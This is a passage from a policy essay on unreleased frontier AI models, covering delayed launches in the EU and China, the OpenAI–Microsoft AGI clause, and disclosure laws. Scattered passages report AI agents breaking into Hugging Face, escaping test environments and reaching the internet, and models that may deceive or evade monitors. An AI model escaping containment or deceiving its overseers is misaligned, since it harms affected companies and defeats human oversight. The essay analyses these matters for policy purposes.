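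The argument for prompt release is strongest for a model that can do most AI research without people. According to Amodei, no such model existed in November. Current models can still influence their successors by writing code or producing training data, but human researchers have more chances to notice a problem. The argument should therefore get stronger as internal models do more of the research, but the danger of misuse also grows.

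Withholding models may also leave society less able to react. Without public use, there are no user reports and much less outside scrutiny. A company could give selected researchers and officials access instead, but the essay's author guesses that this would lose most of the benefits. It would also leave a small group with a powerful tool they could use to gain more power.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this. People learned a good deal about unreleased models without using them. Claude Mythos Preview got a detailed system card, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was front-page news. Johnson writes that a voter backlash against AI helped define the November midterm elections, so people clearly didn't need public access to start worrying.

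But those disclosures each depended on the company, an accident or an employee who wanted to publish, and none showed how well the models did ordinary work. A legislator preparing for job losses, for example, would learn more from watching thousands of businesses use a model than from reading a proof. General alarm doesn't replace that knowledge and might lead to worse policy.

Good evidence also supports Anthropic's statement that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. No customer could use the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July or reached the internet in September. Anthropic's delay to full internal deployment only makes sense if it thinks a model can be dangerous inside the company too. Release can still add danger, because a model that is risky for a few thousand trained employees to use may be much riskier when criminals can use it as well.

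The fears that employees described to Axios support restrictions on internal use at least as strongly as restrictions on release. If a model can deceive its monitors, the company has a problem even before release, especially if the model can change code or run experiments. Stronger classifiers would stop some people from misusing the model but might do little about the model's own goals. To address those, a company would have to limit what the model may do internally, train it differently or stop training more capable models.

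A company could also release a model to the public before using it for AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests this order in a footnote, for models that are nearly or fully able to automate that research. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would make this possible, and outsiders could use the time to test the model and find problems before it helped to build a successor.

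That schedule would have been tight for Mythos Preview. Even if a 90-day wait had started only when Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, it would have ended on 25 May, 15 days before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic would have had to finish its safeguards sooner or keep the model out of capabilities research for longer. The plan also gets harder to follow as models become more dangerous. A company that cannot make a model safe enough for the public within 90 days would have to keep it out of its own research too, or go back to using it before the public does.

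## The European Union and China: the same product launched later in some countries

A company can release an AI product to the public in one country months or years before it does so in another. Europeans have waited for several products that Americans already had. In China, a company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before opening it to the public, and the best-known American chatbots are not offered there.

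Two European laws come up repeatedly in these delays, though neither was written with chatbots in mind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies may do with personal information. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest digital platforms to open some of their functions to competitors.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Law, and who cited it | What changed before the EU launch |
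|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR, the Irish regulator | Clearer information and more control for users |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | GDPR, the Irish regulator (about training) | Meta offered a reduced version |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | DMA, Apple | More languages; Apple announced no specific legal concession |
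| Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | Still absent in November 2026 | DMA, Apple | Talks were continuing |

### Bard and Meta AI: what the regulator asked for

Google opened Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. In May it expanded the chatbot to more than 180 countries but left out the whole EU, 9to5Google reported. Google then planned an EU launch for mid-June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead EU regulator, objected. Silicon Republic quotes the DPC's deputy commissioner as saying that the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, in which a company sets out the risks to people's data and how it will reduce them.

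Google postponed the launch until 13 July. Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023) reports that before the launch Google gave users more information about how it used their data and let them opt out of some uses. The DPC's objection therefore explains about a month of the delay, but Google had already left the EU out for 12 weeks before the DPC objected. It may have expected trouble over the GDPR, but no regulator is known to have told it to wait.

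Britain kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU, yet people there could use Bard from the first day. The ICO (2023), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote to Google on 15 June, 12 weeks after the British launch, to ask for its impact assessments of Bard. Ireland's regulator asked for the same kind of document that week, but before Bard had launched there. How early a regulator steps in can therefore matter as much as what the law requires.

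Italy went further by issuing a binding order against ChatGPT, which was already in use. Its regulator temporarily banned the chatbot in March 2023 over privacy breaches, according to DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*. OpenAI restored access about a month later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

Meta itself decided to hold back its AI assistant in Europe in 2024. In March it told the DPC that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, and in June the DPC asked it to delay the training. OODA Loop's *Meta will not launch Meta AI in Europe for now* quotes Meta's reply that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch the assistant. This case too is often wrongly described as a ban. For example,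 ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025) reported that the regulator had stopped the release.

Meta's reason looks weaker because it launched the assistant in the EU before it had the data it had called necessary. The launch began on 20 March 2025, 18 months after the US launch and five months after the British one, according to Euronews' *Meta rolls out AI tools in EU, despite previous regulatory problems* (2025). Meta did not start training on European users' posts until late May, after it had revised its plans in response to the DPC's concerns. However, *All eyes on Facebook as Meta AI launches in Europe* (Walsh, 2025) describes the European version as a "cut down" product that started in WhatsApp, with Messenger and Instagram to follow.

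Meta did not need approval from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to launch. *Irish privacy watchdog has ‘unresolved questions’ about Meta’s AI tool* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the DPC still had open questions after the rollout began. The DPC dealt with AI-model training separately and asked Meta to report by October on how well its safeguards were working, according to *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025).

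### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off European iPhones that year because of the DMA. American users got the first features in October, and European iPhone users got them on 31 March 2025. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait for their own language anyway. It is hard to say how much of the five-month delay the law caused.

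Siri AI, the assistant Apple introduced in June 2026, is a better test. It can read messages, find files and act inside other apps. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reports Apple's claim that the DMA would force the company to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". Apple proposed an 18-month rollout of the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let rival assistants use the same functions with extra safeguards. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* says that EU regulators accepted none of the company's proposals.

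The European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected this account. Its spokesperson Ricardo Cardoso said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026), a Greek report. Both sides could be right, because the DMA allows Siri AI but sets a condition that Apple was unwilling to meet on the Commission's terms.

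The DMA was very probably the decisive reason that Siri AI was missing from iPhones in the EU. BuzzArena's *iOS 27.3 : la nouvelle version de Siri AI est là* notes that people in France could use it in French on a Mac but not on an iPhone. The Commission has put the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA's strictest rules, but not the Mac's. Some commentators suspect that Apple was using the EU as an excuse. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, a German commentary, argues that Siri AI was probably unfinished and lacked many languages. It did lack German, but language and general readiness can't easily explain why the same assistant was available on one device and not the other. This doesn't settle whether Apple was worried about privacy, as it said, or wanted to keep an advantage over rival assistants.

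In early November 2026, Siri AI was still blocked on European iPhones and Apple had given no launch date, according to the German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. Europeans did not necessarily have much weaker AI as a result. mobiFlip's *Apple* reports that Google supplies the technology underneath Siri AI, and Europeans could use Google's Gemini. But they lacked an assistant with such deep access to their phones.

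### Whether regulation causes the delays

The broadest evidence comes from GovAI's study of 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in Britain. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product.

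The figure of 56 could be too high. The researchers relied on public sources, and companies have a reason to blame a regulator rather than admit a product isn't ready. Meta also accounts for a disproportionate share of the delays. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, so its disputes with European regulators have a large effect on the average.

Other explanations do not fit the individual cases well, though. Language does not explain why Ireland, which is English-speaking, did not get Bard when Britain did. Weak demand probably does not explain why 180 other countries came before one of the world's richest markets. A chip shortage might lead a company to launch in fewer countries at a time, but it does not explain why the 27 that shared a regulator were the ones left out. Any of these factors could still have added to a delay that regulation started.

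A delay can apply to only one way of using a model. Claude 3 Opus, the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in 2024, became available in Anthropic's web app 71 days later in Europe than in the United States. Developers in Europe could build it into their own software from the first day, so a French company could sell a product based on the model before its staff could use the web app.

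Images, audio and video seem to face more obstacles than text. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, according to Xataka On's *The EU Won't Receive Meta’s Next Major AI Models*. It did much the same in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although they could use products that others had built with the model. Meta was giving away the weights, so it had no subscription revenue to lose in Europe.

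GovAI found that delays became rarer over time. From January to May 2026, none of the publicly released models in its data was late or absent in the EU or Britain. The models Europeans lacked were unavailable to the public everywhere, above all Claude Mythos Preview. In May, The Parliament Magazine complained in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks and governments could not test their defences against Mythos. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, reports that OpenAI offered the EU access to its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 11 May, while Anthropic and the Commission had no agreement.

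A month later, the US export-control order took Fable 5 away from customers everywhere. GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. That seems right for the strongest models, because EU regulation can make a company hesitate to launch in Europe, but the US government has shown that it can cut off Europeans who already have access. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, allied governments had mixed reactions to learning this.

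### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act had little to do with these delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had held back any model, but its study ends in May 2026, before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August.

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before launching a model. But the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

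The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They must also have outside experts test the models, monitor them once they are on the market and report serious incidents. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models that a developer does not release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably the better one, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Some requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed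 summary of their training data.

On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that her staff had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's Portuguese report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

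Press reports overstated how far this had gone. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies, but in November Virkkunen still described an investigation as a possible next step. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had itself evaluated a model, restricted one or fined anybody under these powers. Three civil-society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, had urged EU leaders to use all these powers if necessary, up to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about themselves.

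Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That is reasonable advice about customers, but if developers followed it and kept using such systems themselves, a threat to restrict market access would have much less force because they would have no product in Europe to lose.

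### China: approval before launch

China reviews chatbots before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under the Measures, public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, these services include general chatbots. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) mentions the Measures as an example of regulation that could affect which questions a model refuses to answer.

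The company carries out the assessment itself or hires someone to do it. A technical document that China's standards body published in early 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and violations of copyright or privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set that it is supposed to answer, so a developer can't pass by having the model avoid politics altogether.

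The company then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The national office reviews the application next. Officials call the procedure a filing, but it works much like a licence because the company has to complete it before opening the service. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. An app that only uses somebody else's registered model can go through a simpler local procedure.

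Baidu, China's largest search company, had to wait for this system to be set up. It presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and gave access to invited users and some business customers. Everyone else got access on 31 August, 168 days later. The Measures had taken effect only 16 days before that, so most of the delay came before the final procedure applied.

Baidu may have needed some of that time anyway. Its March presentation used recorded demonstrations, and serving the whole country would have taken far more computing power than serving invited users. But three other Chinese developers, SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu, opened chatbots to the public on the same Thursday. Approval almost certainly set the date, since companies with different models and chip supplies were unlikely to have all finished that day by coincidence.

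Both China and foreign developers restrict Chinese access to foreign systems. China's internet controls block ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't offer it there. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software developers in China from using its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. Chinese approval alone would therefore not make these models available to Chinese customers.

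Device makers have usually turned to local partners. Samsung has used Baidu's models in phones it sells in China, and Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for Apple Intelligence there. Even so, Apple said in June 2026 that Siri AI and its other new AI features would not be available in China while it worked "through regulatory requirements", as Engadget reported. When such a product arrives, it may have the same name as the American one but run on a different model, so its launch is weak evidence that people in the two countries have access to the same abilities.

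The Chinese rules do not apply to an organisation that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore use an AGI-level system for its own research indefinitely without registering it. If the developer later wanted to release the system to the public, the standard tests would mostly cover the content it generates for users. A system that passed could still be dangerous in ways the tests do not measure. If the system failed, the developer could still use it internally.

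## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A private contract can also determine who gets an AGI-level system. From 2019, OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded AGI, so Microsoft would have lost valuable rights after a formal declaration that OpenAI had built it. The companies revised this clause in 2025 and seem to have dropped most or all of it in April 2026.

### How a declaration could have legal effect

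Contracts often make someone's rights depend on a future event. Such a contract defines the event, who decides whether it has happened, and the consequences. Under a disability insurance policy, for example, payments may start only once a doctor certifies that the policyholder can't work. Similarly, OpenAI's board could have put GPT-4 outside Microsoft's licence by declaring it an AGI, but the same statement from a researcher would not have affected the licence.

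OpenAI (2019) announced Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion, in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power. It thought building a product would change its focus, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI as saying the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If he was right, OpenAI could also have withheld a model that fell well short of AGI.

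The announcement described AGI as a system that could reach world-expert level in more fields than any one human. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the companies' 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. The contract defines AGI differently, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A brilliant scientific assistant that needed constant supervision might meet the announcement's definition but not the contract's.

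VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that, according to OpenAI's website, the six members of the non-profit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to give a board this decision but that he saw no legal impediment. He thought a "big dispute" was possible because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission.

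Under the website's wording, Microsoft would have kept its licence to older models and lost only the AGI system. Some press accounts, such as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, describe a harsher rule under which declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's access. Either way, Microsoft's customers would not have received the AGI system unless OpenAI agreed to a new deal.

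By declaring AGI, OpenAI would have gained sole control of its most valuable system, and Microsoft would have lost a product it had helped to pay for. But an early declaration would have been risky for OpenAI, which ran its models on Microsoft's computers and would have needed them for the new system too. OpenAI had more reason to wait until it had another source of computing power, and to use the possibility of a declaration as a bargaining tool until then. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw the clause as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

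The two companies also disagreed about how close AGI was. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Wall Street Journal report from the contract talks, OpenAI executives including Sam Altman believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Each man's view suited his company's interests, though both may have been sincere.

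### The reported profit test

In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have reached AGI only once its systems had "the ability" to earn the maximum total profits that its first backers, including Microsoft, could claim, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report, which took these terms from documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

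The wording Willison quotes refers to the "ability" to earn $100 billion, so an unreleased system could qualify. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* instead describes the test as met when a model generates that amount, which would mean that OpenAI had to earn the money first. Even under the wording Willison quotes, it would be hard to prove that a system that had never had a paying customer could earn that much. The most convincing proof would be to sell it, and Microsoft would presumably have kept its rights while OpenAI did so.

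If the test did require actual profits, a declaration was many years away. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, and The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the company did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Even if it had made $25 billion a year from then on, its profits would not have totaled $100 billion until the end of 2032.

The target may also have been rising. California Insider, reporting from the Musk trial, describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that put the company's target return at $92 billion on a $13 billion investment. The target was to grow with inflation and by another 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four 20% increases would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test used the same figure, AGI would have become harder to declare each year, however capable the models were.

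This version strongly favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI could have built a system that outperformed people at most paid work and still been unable to declare it AGI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. Outsiders could not have seen this from OpenAI's public definition, which still referred to economically valuable work.

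Press accounts conflict on what an AGI declaration would have done at this stage. heise online cites a New York Times report that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology at AGI, a rule meant to stop Microsoft from misusing it. But The Decoder relays a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Under the second account, Microsoft would have little to lose from a declaration before 2030, which fits poorly with the report that it was pushing to remove the clause.

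### October 2025: experts to check the claim

On 28 October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, which Microsoft (2025) summarised in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A system declared to be AGI could therefore have reached Microsoft's customers.

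Microsoft would still have lost a good deal if the panel had agreed with OpenAI:

- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's position as the only cloud service selling direct programming access to the models
- its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Transformer puts at roughly 20%
- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted through 2030.

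Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year. Microsoft's 20% share would have been $10 billion, which OpenAI could have kept once the panel had verified AGI. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would have indirectly recovered about $2.7 billion as a shareholder and lost about $7.3 billion a year overall, ignoring tax. OpenAI's incentive to declare AGI therefore grew with its sales, and it had good reason to do so as soon as it thought the panel would agree.

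The rule on research methods matters most for unreleased systems. In its summary, Microsoft counts "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research, not as ordinary models. Its rights to such a model would have ended when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. A verified declaration would therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to an AGI-level system that OpenAI kept for its own staff, although Microsoft could have used the same system through 2032 if OpenAI had offered it to customers.

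The clause gave OpenAI a contractual reason to keep its best system internal. OpenAI might still have preferred not to declare AGI, because the panel's finding could have alerted competitors and governments. It also had less to lose by staying silent as time passed, since Microsoft's research rights would expire after 2030 anyway. The revenue share, however, gave OpenAI a reason to seek verification, because the payments would end only when the panel verified AGI.

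The panel could protect Microsoft from a false declaration of AGI, but the published terms did not let it investigate a system that OpenAI had not declared. The terms also did not require OpenAI to announce AGI once it had achieved it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies had not named the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would use. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but did not say what they were (OpenAI, 2026).

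An internal system would have been especially hard to assess. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone can measure a system's performance at economically valuable work if it has not been deployed, or if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. The panel could have given the system realistic tasks and compared its work with that of professionals. But the panel would have depended on OpenAI for access, and short trials might have missed failures that appear only after months in a real job.

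### April 2026: payments no longer depend on progress

The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft thought this might breach the existing contract.

In *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2026) says its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, although its products will normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap.

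Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), a Brazilian report, says that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

Most of the clause probably no longer has any effect. A declaration can no longer stop the payments, and Microsoft has no exclusive licence left to lose. But Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or research methods, so the October rule on research may have survived. If so, a verified declaration could still end Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI keeps internal. The full contract would settle this, but the companies have published only a summary.

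The April terms still appear to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, which once said the board would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, no longer mentions that decision.

| Version | Who decides, and how | What Microsoft would lose | Would its customers get the declared system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause, from OpenAI's statements and the 2019 contract | OpenAI's board; better than humans at most economically valuable work | Any right to the AGI system | Only under a new deal |
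| 2023 agreement, from press reports | Decider unclear; systems able to make about $100 billion in profit | Access to new technology, though one source disagreed | Probably not |
| October 2025, from the published summary | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies; definition unpublished | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights | Yes, through 2032, unless OpenAI kept it internal |
| April 2026, from the published summary | No procedure mentioned | No revenue; possibly research rights | Yes, through 2032, if OpenAI releases it |

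Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in return for income that a declaration of AGI cannot cut off. OpenAI gained more freedom to choose its business partners but lost the largest financial reward for declaring AGI. It may still want the label to attract customers, staff and investors, but claiming to have AGI invites questions from regulators about how the company controls the system.

OpenAI's public language changed over this period. The Decoder notes that in August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Thirteen months later, after the April agreement, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the slogan about an "AGI era". The change may have had nothing to do with the contract, since Astra was much more capable than the models of 2025. But by then OpenAI could use the term without starting an argument over Microsoft's payments.

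### How much to infer from silence

A forecaster might treat the lack of an AGI announcement as evidence that no developer has built AGI. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a developer with AGI would be to announce it.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20% chance that some developer already has AGI, or odds of 1 to 4. Let *d* be the chance that such a developer would have announced it by now. If developers without AGI never claim to have it, silence multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 90%, the odds fall to 1 to 40, or about 2%. If *d* is 20%, they fall only to 1 to 5, or about 17%.

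The clause could have changed *d* greatly even if OpenAI's models stayed the same. Under the reported profit test, *d* would have been very low for years, because OpenAI could not have made a valid declaration until it could show enormous earning power. Under the October 2025 terms, *d* would have been much higher for a system on sale, since a declaration could save OpenAI billions of dollars a year, but lower for an internal system that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. Since April 2026, *d* has depended mainly on publicity, secrecy and regulation.

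The clause involved only OpenAI and Microsoft, so it cannot explain why other developers have not declared AGI. Employees might also leak news of a system's abilities, but outsiders would still have to decide whether those abilities amounted to AGI.

A declaration that AGI has been achieved can also be weak evidence. In late 2025 OpenAI stood to gain a lot from declaring AGI, so outsiders would have had reason to doubt the claim until the panel agreed. An AGI announcement now might come with no outside verification, and people without access to the system would have to judge it from whatever test results the developer chose to publish.

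## What developers must disclose about models they have not released

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the EU clearly requires a developer to tell the public that a particular unreleased model exists, however capable it is. But California requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The EU's AI Act may require more detail, but it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses.

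### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws can therefore cover a company before it finishes a model, and even if it never sells the model.

The laws treat deployment and internal use differently. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. By the time it deploys a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate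 it does not count as deployment.

In a limited release, it can be hard to tell whether partners are mainly evaluating a model or mainly using it. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, several weeks after many partners received the model. SB 53 did not yet require a report if they were mainly evaluating it, but the report was arguably due in March if they were mainly using it to secure their software. The law doesn't specify how to determine the main purpose.

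A company that uses its model only internally must still publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

"Catastrophic" here means that a model contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. A developer that had built AGI would not have to report that fact. It would only have to summarise its assessment of whether using the system internally could lead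 to such a catastrophe.

The public does not see these summaries. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists an amendment that removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. The final law exempts the summaries from public-records requests and allows only officials with a specific need to know to see them. It expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' warnings with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. A legislator drafting an AI bill may therefore be unable to read them.

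New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states. The bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does differ in some ways that matter for unreleased models:

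- A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than quarterly summaries.
- The office may share the summaries with other government bodies.
- Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.
- The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the duties could grow without a new law.

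The registration form covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but the law does not require the company to list its models. New York will publish the names of the registered companies. From the form, officials will know which companies to ask about unreleased models, but not what those models are.

The New York bill also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A journalist probably still couldn't obtain one through a records request, because a separate rule requires the office to protect them from unauthorised access.

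Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law otherwise closely follows the other two. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, and developers must also summarise their internal-use risk assessments for the state every three months.

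The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, describes the audit in detail. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit is an independent check on what the company says about internal use, and California and New York have no equivalent. But the auditor mainly assesses whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

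The states also require reports of "critical safety incidents". California gives developers 15 days after discovery to report, while New York and the engrossed Illinois bill give them 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Few incidents are serious enough to qualify. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would count only if it resulted in death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 may not have qualified, since it is not known to have injured anyone and its known costs were far below $1 billion. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in tests designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether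 this exclusion applies. They could also dispute whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially greater risk.

Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection. The section does not mention journalists, so it would not have protected employees for speaking to Axios in November.

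California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is only about 0.2% of revenue, so the publicity may matter more to these companies than the fines.

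### When internal use counts in Europe

The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems built with them, such as chatbots and coding assistants. The Act covers a system once a company places it on the EU market or puts it into service there, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the main provision on scope mentions only placing them on the market.

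The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a product reaches the market or enters service. A developer can therefore train a model and experiment on it without the Act's duties applying. It is less clear when the exclusion ends for a model that is still in development but that researchers already use every day to write code.

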